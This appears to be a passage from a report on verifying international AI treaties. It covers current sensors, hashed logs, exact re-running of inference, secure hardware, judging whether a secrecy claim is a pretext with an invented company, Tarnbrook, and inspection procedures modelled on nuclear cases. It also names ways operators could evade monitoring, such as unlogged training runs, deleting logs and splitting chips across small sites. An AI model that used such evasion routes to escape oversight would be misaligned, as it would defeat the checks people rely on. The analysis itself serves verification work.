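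Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each tested a single chip, and Kimpson used a model far smaller than commercial ones. Rahman and Tajdari tested machines with up to eight chips. Nobody has published the same measurements from a working data centre with thousands of chips.

The experiments may also overstate how well the sensors work, because every training recording that Gargiulo and Kulp made contained at least one complete update of the weights. Modern training includes long stretches of inference, and a five-second sample could easily fall within one of them, so inspectors would need to monitor continuously.

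Sensors can leak secrets too. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used similar physical signals to work out a model's structure and even its weights, so a detailed recording of the current is itself sensitive. A sealed device could analyse the signal on site, report only "consistent with the declaration" or "not consistent", and then delete the recording. Rahman and Tajdari's slow readings reveal much less but are easier to fake.

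### Logs that the operator can't rewrite

An inspector could answer most questions from an operator's logs, if the logs could be trusted. An inspector who is given a hash of a log today can check later whether the log has been changed, without reading it now. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly rebuild the file from the hash alone.

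Suppose a company sends the inspectorate a hash of that day's log every night. The inspectorate learns nothing about the company's work from the hash. Six months later, the inspectorate asks for the log of 3 March, calculates its hash and compares it with the one it received that night. If they match, the company has not changed the log since. A digital signature on each hash would stop the company from claiming that someone else had sent it.

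Hash commitments are ordinary technology, and companies could begin using them immediately. They protect a record only from the day the operator commits to it, so they are much less useful if they start after an accusation. They also don't show whether a log was accurate when it was written. A company could falsely record every evening that it had served customers all day, and the hashes would show only that the entries hadn't been changed since. Inspectors therefore need some way to test whether the log's contents are true.

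### Re-running a sample of the declared work

If a log records that a model gave a certain answer to a question, an inspector can run the same model on the same question and compare the answers. For years this gave only approximate matches, because computers round the result after almost every calculation, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. AI chips do many additions at once, in an order that can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles together. A cheater could therefore blame any small difference on rounding.

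Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these differences are usually not random. On Nvidia chips, two runs gave exactly the same result, down to the last digit, if the conditions were the same. The exceptions came from a few software routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. To make an exact check possible, an operator has to record five things:

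- the model of chip
- the exact weights
- how it divided the work between chips
- the versions of the software
- how many requests the chip was processing together at each step

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors, including their rounding errors, so inspectors would not always need the same expensive hardware. The operator could store a hash of one result from late in the calculation instead of every intermediate result, because an earlier numerical change would almost certainly alter that hash. Rounding errors can also show that the operator used different software from what it declared.

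Inspectors need to re-run only a small random sample of the records. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check k records, the probability of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With one false record in 1,000, a sample of 3,200 finds one about 96% of the time. The total number of records hardly matters, so the same sample size works for a company with a million records or a billion. But if only one record in 10,000 is false, a sample of 3,200 finds one only about 27% of the time, and inspectors would need about 32,000 records to reach 96% again. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors could do this work continuously.

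The operator must commit to its logs before it learns which records the inspectors will choose. Checking a sample of records can reveal false entries but not missing ones, so a company that trained a forbidden model and did not log the training would pass every test of its log. Inspectors therefore also need to compare the logged work with the site's power use and number of chips. Re-running the declared work helps with this comparison because it shows how much energy the work should have used, which leaves less room for hidden work.

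Cankaya tested inference but not training, which uses additional calculations. Some of these may add numbers in an unpredictable order. Developers can choose versions with a predictable order, and some already do because it makes training easier to reproduce. But most proposed agreements would limit large training runs, and nobody has yet shown an exact check of one. For now, inspectors could re-run short stretches of training between two saved copies of the weights and accept an approximate match, which would leave a determined developer some room to cheat.

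The check also requires the weights and, for a company that serves the public, real customers' questions. If inspectors took these away, they would hold the company's most valuable property. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests building small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. The company's data would go in, and only the result of the comparison would come out. The paper lists such clusters among the things that still need to be built.

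### Protected hardware and secure rooms

Some chips can already run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip then signs a statement identifying the program it ran. An inspector who trusts the chip could learn that an approved program had checked the weights or logs, and see the result without seeing the data.

*Beyond Training* (2026) rates this kind of signed statement for inference as a near-term option. It says two more ambitious tools still need research: a certificate from the hardware for every output, and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a company prove mathematically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data behind it.

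Protected hardware requires both the inspectors and the company to trust whoever made the chip. The inspectors may suspect a hidden weakness if the inspected country designed or manufactured it, as may the company if a rival country did. Many existing chips also lack the necessary features, and replacing them would take years.

The alternative is to let a few people read the records in a controlled place. Courts have already made AI companies do this. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI in California agreed with the company on rules for inspecting its training data. Their representatives could read it at OpenAI's office in San Francisco, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave their phones and cameras outside. They could take notes but not copy the data into them.

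These rules are close to managed access, and they are good evidence that an AI company can show valuable data to hostile readers under strict conditions. But a court could punish OpenAI for refusing or for hiding files, and an international inspectorate might not have that power. The authors also had a narrower question, whether their books were in the data, so they could search for particular texts. An inspector looking for a forbidden training run would need to know whether the company had handed over all its records, and couldn't learn that from the files in a reading room.

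The newspapers' case in New York exposed a different weakness, because the newspapers' experts worked on machines that OpenAI provided. They searched its training data on two virtual machines, which are separate computers simulated on a larger one. In November 2024 the newspapers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased search results from one of them. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not the original file names and folder structure, and the newspapers said they had to repeat a good deal of work. They also said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI disputed their account and blamed a change the newspapers had requested to the machine.

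An inspectorate could avoid this kind of argument by keeping its work on a machine that stays in the company's building but that neither side can change without the other. Each evening, both sides could take a hash of the inspectors' notes and search results. If files then disappeared, the hashes would show that something had changed, though the two sides might still disagree about why.

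## How to judge whether a secrecy claim is a pretext

Inspectors can use the technical checks on an AI site only if the operator lets them. If it refuses and says that a check would expose trade secrets, they learn almost nothing about what its chips have been computing, and can judge only how it behaves. Six questions would help them decide whether the secrecy claim is a pretext:

1. Does the claim name a specific secret?
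2. Did the operator make it before or after the site came under suspicion?
3. Has the operator's account changed?
4. Will the operator accept a substitute measure, meaning another way of answering the inspectors' question?
5. Has anyone altered the site or its records during the wait?
6. Do the customers, sales and staff fit the stated business?

These questions come from comparing disputes such as those over Kalaye and Resende. Nobody has tested them on a large number of genuine and false secrecy claims, so inspectors could use the answers to decide what to ask for next, but not to prove a violation.

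### How honest and dishonest operators tend to answer

An operator with a real secret can usually say what kind of thing it is, and where it is, without giving it away. Squassoni and Fite report that at Resende, Brazil named the magnetic bearings in its centrifuges. Brazil said the technology had taken twenty years of research and a billion dollars, according to MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004). Because Brazil had named the bearings, the inspectors knew which part of the machine the claim covered and could ask to see the rest. A cheat has reason to stay vague, because he can then extend the claim to whatever inspectors ask for next.

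A specific statement also gives inspectors something to check. In 2003 the IAEA found particles of depleted uranium at the Tehran Research Reactor that matched nothing Iran had declared. Iran suggested that some had come from shielded containers sent from abroad, and named the countries. The IAEA compared the particles with samples from those countries and concluded that the containers could have been the source.

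An honest operator may still refuse to say exactly what it is protecting. A cloud company may have promised not to name a customer, and a developer that mentions a new way of linking chips tells competitors what to investigate. Before inspectors treat a refusal as evidence of a pretext, they could let the operator describe the secret to one person whom both sides trust.

A company with a genuine secret has usually taken steps to protect it before the dispute, such as confidentiality clauses, restricted passes or locked cabinets. An operator that invents a secret when inspectors arrive will struggle to produce an old contract, especially if the customer should also hold a copy. But most companies have never had a reason to tell an inspectorate what they keep secret, so it is normal for them to raise the matter only when inspectors ask for access. A young company may also have protected its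 secrets badly. And a cheat that planned ahead would have the contracts ready, so old contracts are only moderate evidence of honesty.

An operator hiding a violation has to fit its account to what inspectors know, so the account tends to change as they learn more. In February 2003 Iran said it had tested centrifuge rotors both with and without an inert gas. In August it said it had used no gas, which was further from the truth because it had run a test with xenon. That September the IAEA's Board noted that some of Iran's statements had undergone "significant and material changes".

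Western diplomats told Sully (2003), a broadcast reporter in Vienna, that Iran had changed its story five or six times and that this proved it had lied. Iran had lied, but a company can change its story honestly, because its first answer often comes from a press officer or local manager who does not know what the engineers did. To tell the difference, inspectors should ask whether the operator corrected itself before they found the mistake, and whether the new account gives them more to check.

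The most informative test is probably to offer the operator a substitute for a visit. An operator that only wants to protect a secret should welcome a measure that protects it and still lets inspectors answer their question. An operator that is cheating has as much to fear from a good substitute as from a visit. Inspectors should look closely at which measures the operator refuses, because a cheat may readily accept one that would not expose it, as Iran did when it let inspectors visit Kalaye but not take samples.

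Refusing a single substitute measure is weak evidence of a pretext, since the measure may carry risks of its own. A sensor on a chip's power cable could reveal details of a model, and re-running logged work may require the consent of a customer who is slow to reply. Inspectors should therefore offer several measures that expose different things. An honest operator would find it much harder to justify refusing all of them.

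An operator that expects a check to clear it also has good reason not to rebuild rooms or delete logs while it waits. But data centres change all the time as staff replace failed chips and software deletes old logs on a schedule, and building work may follow a contract signed a year earlier. Inspectors need to know when someone ordered the change, whether that person knew about their request, and whether the operator warned them first. They also need a record of how the site looked before the change. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes visits during construction to check for hidden rooms, and notes from those visits would make later changes easier to spot.

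Customers, sales and staff are hard to fake together, because outsiders hold many of the records. Staff records are especially useful evidence at an AI site, since a company that only runs finished models has little need for a team of training researchers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone building AI far more capable than people, which they think could cause human extinction. One possible check under the treaty is tracking where people who once did restricted research now work. An honest start-up could still look suspicious if it bought chips before it had customers, and a real business could look normal while also breaking the rules.

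### Kalaye, Resende and an invented cloud company

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 operations. Inspectors receive a tip about Tarnbrook, an invented cloud company with 14,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Tarnbrook says its customers only run models that are already trained. The inspectors ask to enter its second hall and read its job logs. Tarnbrook refuses, saying a hospital group keeps patient records on 2,000 chips in that hall.

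| Question | Kalaye | Resende | Tarnbrook (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific secret? | None; Iran relied on its legal rights | Yes, the magnetic bearings | Yes, patient records on 2,000 chips |
| Claimed before suspicion? | No, but the refusal fitted Iran's wider policy | Raised before the plant held any uranium gas | Yes, in a contract 18 months old |
| Changed account? | Yes, repeatedly | Brazil gave ground on access but kept to its reason | Yes; it now says some customers also do a little training |
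| Accepts a substitute? | Only visits without samples, until August | Yes, extra surveillance | Accepts power sensors and chip tests, but wants customers' consent before re-running work |
| Alterations during the wait? | Yes, before sampling | Covers, but no past enrichment to hide | Software deleted 11 days of logs on its usual schedule |
| Business fits? | No; a state body owned the supposed watchmaker | Yes, Brazil had two power reactors to fuel | Invoices cover 60% of the computing |

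Evidence of a pretext at Kalaye built up gradually. In February 2003 Iran refused the inspectors' request and offered a legal argument that was partly right, which gave them reason to ask again but not to conclude much. By August Iran had also changed its account and altered the site.

Brazil's answers are consistent with having a real secret and no violation to hide, but a buyer of stolen bearings could have given the same ones. Critics published by the Wisconsin Project argued that the IAEA had a long history of protecting commercial secrets, so Brazil may not have needed its screens. Neither case is a fair test of the six questions, because the questions are partly based on these cases.

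Tarnbrook's answers are mixed, as many real ones probably would be. The hospital's records are no reason to keep inspectors away from the other 12,000 chips. Tarnbrook's invoices leave 40% of its computing unexplained, which is equivalent to 5,600 chips. At a normal rate of use, that many chips would need about 17 months to perform 10^26 operations, so the inspectors should ask for invoices going back at least that far. But the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. The same chips could reach that limit in about five days, so even a one-week gap in the accounts would matter.

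### How much a refusal should change an inspector's mind

If inspectors simply counted how many questions an operator failed, they would treat every answer as equally informative. Bayes' rule instead weighs each piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a site is cheating than if it is honest:

odds of cheating after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if cheating ÷ probability of the evidence if honest)

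Suppose inspectors initially put the chance that a site is cheating at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If 90% of cheats and 60% of honest firms would refuse a first request, the likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. A refusal therefore raises the odds to 1.5 to 9, or a chance of about 14%. The increase is small because most honest firms would refuse too. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

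| What happens | Probability if cheating | Probability if honest | Likelihood ratio | Chance of cheating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator refuses the first request | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | About 14% |
| It then refuses every substitute | 60% | 5% | 12 | About 67% |
| It then alters the site | 50% | 10% | 5 | About 91% |
| Or, after the first refusal, it accepts a substitute | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | About 7% |
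| The substitute gives a clean result | 20% | 98% | 0.20 | About 1.4% |

In an example with 1,000 suspected sites, 100 of which are cheating, 90 cheats and 540 honest firms refuse the first request. Of those, 54 cheats and 27 honest firms also refuse every substitute, so two in three of the firms still refusing are cheating. Of these 81 firms, 27 cheats and about three honest firms then alter their sites. The other 36 cheats and 513 honest firms accept a substitute, and about seven of those cheats and 503 of those honest firms get a clean result.

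The result depends heavily on the assumption that only 5% of honest firms would refuse every substitute. If 20% would, perhaps because their customers forbade every substitute, the likelihood ratio would fall from 12 to 3, and a firm's refusal would raise the chance that it is cheating to about 33% instead of 67%. Inspectors can't get the true refusal rate among honest firms from published cases, because honest firms rarely appear in them.

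The result also depends on the probability of cheating that inspectors start with. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that if less computing is enough to break an agreement, inspectors have to look for smaller sites, and many more ordinary buildings become candidates. The chance of cheating at any one of them is then lower. If inspectors started at 1% instead of 10%, they would put the chance that an operator was cheating at about 48%, not 91%, after it refused everything and altered its site.

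Multiplying the ratios also ignores the links between a firm's actions. It is valid only if, among cheats and among honest firms, one action does not make the next more or less likely. An honest firm that is moving to another building may refuse every substitute because its staff are overstretched, and it will also be moving machines. If 30% of the honest firms that refuse every substitute then alter their sites, instead of 10%, the alteration raises the chance of cheating to about 77% instead of 91%.

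A clean result can also mislead, because a cheat is most likely to accept a substitute measure when it expects to pass. If 80% of the cheats that accept one get a clean result, instead of 20%, that result lowers the estimated chance of cheating only from about 7% to about 5%. Inspectors learn much more from a clean result if they chose the measure themselves and the operator could not prepare for it.

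Inspectors should estimate each probability for operators that have behaved the same way up to that point. They should also avoid counting one fact twice. The locked building and the missing keys at Kalaye, for instance, were a single refusal.

### A real secret and a violation in the same room

This calculation estimates how likely a site is to be cheating, not whether its secret is real. If 80% of cheats and 80% of honest firms have valuable secrets, the likelihood ratio is 1, so proof that a site has such a secret does not change the estimated probability that it is cheating.

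An operator's motives may also be mixed. A developer could carry out a forbidden training run on chips linked by a network design that competitors would want to copy. Its engineers might support refusing an inspection because they sincerely feared a leak, while its managers supported it because they feared discovery. Iran may have been in this position at Kalaye, since it also had foreign suppliers to protect.

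Inspectors may never learn which motive mattered more, but they can decide on access without knowing. They can accept that the secret is real and ask how else the operator can show that no violation took place. For example, Tarnbrook could keep the hospital's records closed while a sealed device checked whether the same chips were training a model. Motive would matter more if someone later had to decide whether to punish the company for refusing.

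Sometimes no measure can both protect the secret and test for the violation. For example, the only convincing evidence about a training run might be in the code that a competitor most wants. Someone then has to decide whether to protect the secret or allow the inspection. The inspectors are poorly placed to decide this because they are a party to the dispute.

### Deciding a disputed claim

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, six of which include challenge inspections of suspected sites, according to their tables. They assessed only whether the proposed checks were technically feasible, and left out legal, commercial and sovereignty issues, all of which a disputed secrecy claim could raise.

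An agreement could handle such disputes in several ways, and would probably need to combine them.

| Design | How it helps inspectors | Risk to an honest company | How a cheat could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Ends talks that only buy time | Customers may not consent quickly enough | Removes the evidence before the limit |
| Automatic preservation of records | Keeps evidence while the two sides argue | It holds private data for longer than it promised | Deletes records before the request arrives |
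| Neutral technical panel | Lets someone examine the secret without showing it to the inspectors | More people learn the secret | Objects to each proposed member |
| Escalation | Makes continued refusal more costly | A mistaken suspicion becomes expensive | Gives up a little at each stage |

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, known as the JCPOA, set a 24-day limit for resolving disputes over access to undeclared sites. Under the text annexed to UN Security Council *Resolution 2231*, the IAEA first had to explain its concern about a site and ask Iran to respond. If Iran's answer did not settle the matter, the IAEA could request access, with written reasons, and Iran could propose another way to resolve the concern. They had 14 days from the request to agree. A commission of the deal's eight members then had 7 days to advise on what Iran should do, by consensus or by at least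 five votes, and Iran had 3 days to do it. Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* explains that Iran, China and Russia could not block a decision unless a Western member joined them.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* contrasted this procedure with the "anytime/anywhere" inspections that the deal's earlier outline had seemed to promise. The wait could also be longer than 24 days, because the deal set no time limit on the exchange of explanations before the request for access. Still, 24 days would have been much better than the 24 weeks that inspectors waited at Kalaye. An AI agreement would need much shorter limits, because logs are easy to delete.

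A time limit also has no effect until someone triggers it, and under the deal only the IAEA could do that, according to INSS's *JCPOA Provisions for Access to Suspect Sites*. In 2020, Iran kept inspectors out of Varamin and Marivan for seven months. The deal was still formally in force, but its time limit didn't apply because the Agency had requested access under the Additional Protocol, which has no such limit. The commission might not have helped anyway, because the United States had left the deal in 2018 and the four remaining Western members needed a fifth vote from Iran, Russia or China.

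Scher and colleagues propose a faster procedure for AI. A government accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. If a governing council called for a challenge inspection, the government would have to open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another member state could inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not give inspectors the power to search people.

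The council is the weak point in this plan. It would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. The draft article on inspections makes no exception for a member whose own site is under suspicion, so either country could veto an inspection of its own companies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's executive council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. That rule is better for disputed secrecy claims because a government with something to hide can't stop an inspection by deadlocking the council.

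The draft also forbids countries from destroying chips without supervision, even broken ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes jointly monitored gates, which it describes as feasible within two years, and cameras focused on the chips inside data centres. Such measures would make it hard to remove the machines secretly, but they would not protect the logs. To preserve the logs, the company could copy them to a sealed drive that nobody reads until the dispute is over.

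Neither procedure gives the final decision to a neutral technical panel. Governments made that decision under the Iran deal, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that the IAEA was not a party to the deal. The council in Scher and colleagues' draft could call closed technical sessions but would decide for itself. A panel could borrow the draft's rule that inspectors must be acceptable to both the accuser and the accused, with a technical body helping to keep lists of approved people. If governments agreed on the lists before any dispute, a host could not reject one name after another as the deadline approached.

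A panel of three engineers from such a list could judge secrecy claims. They would look behind the cover or read the contract, then report only whether the secret is what the company described and whether the substitute it offers would detect the suspected violation. Suitable people would be hard to find because many who understand large AI systems have worked for competing companies.

The panel would also have to keep its notes away from governments. Scher and colleagues' draft allows inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but it also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives. An American or Chinese company could reasonably fear that the rival government would read whatever the body learned about it.

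If the dispute continues and the technical body cannot get enough assurance about a group of chips, the draft requires the operator to switch them off under supervision. The operator could then no longer gain from waiting, just as Brazil gained nothing at Resende while the dispute held up production. If chips rent for an illustrative $2 an hour each, switching off Tarnbrook's 14,000 would cost about $670,000 a day. That loss would put strong pressure on a company that was cheating, but imposing it on an honest one would be a very costly mistake.

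The more harm a step would do if the suspicion were wrong, the more evidence it should need. Inspectors could act on a fairly weak suspicion when ordering a company to preserve its logs, because the order would do little harm to an innocent company. The draft's further steps include sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI sites. An estimate of 91% would be far too low to justify a strike, even if the figures behind it were real, because about one in eleven such firms would be innocent.

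### Whether these rules invite fishing

A rival could abuse any of these procedures to gather secrets. It could make a vague accusation against a competitor's best data centre, learn what it could from the visit, and then accuse another site. Reza Aghazadeh made a similar objection in June 2003, when he said that Kalaye was a "non-nuclear location" and that allowing samples there would expose Iran to many similar requests, according to Electricity Forum's *Iran reiterates no sampling at alleged nuke plant*. Iran was hiding a violation at the time, but an honest government might have the same worry.

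Agreements can make it harder to use inspections to fish for information. The Iran deal required the Agency to make its requests in good faith and keep them to the minimum it needed. Scher and colleagues would require credible information before a challenge inspection and allow no more than 20 a year in any one country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters of chips. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accuser that abuses the procedure may have to pay some of the inspection's cost.

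These limits also give cheats some protection. A government could plant false leads until its accusers had used up their 20 inspections, and a company could split its chips among sites too small to qualify. A demand for credible information may force an accuser to reveal an intelligence source or drop the case.

Limiting what each inspection reveals would be safer than making inspections very rare. If a sealed device reports only whether the chips' activity matches the operator's declaration, a rival has little to gain from requesting the test repeatedly. Similarly, if Aghazadeh's description of Kalaye had been true, Iran could safely have allowed as many swipes as inspectors wanted, because samples from a workshop that had never held enriched uranium would have shown little more than ordinary dust.
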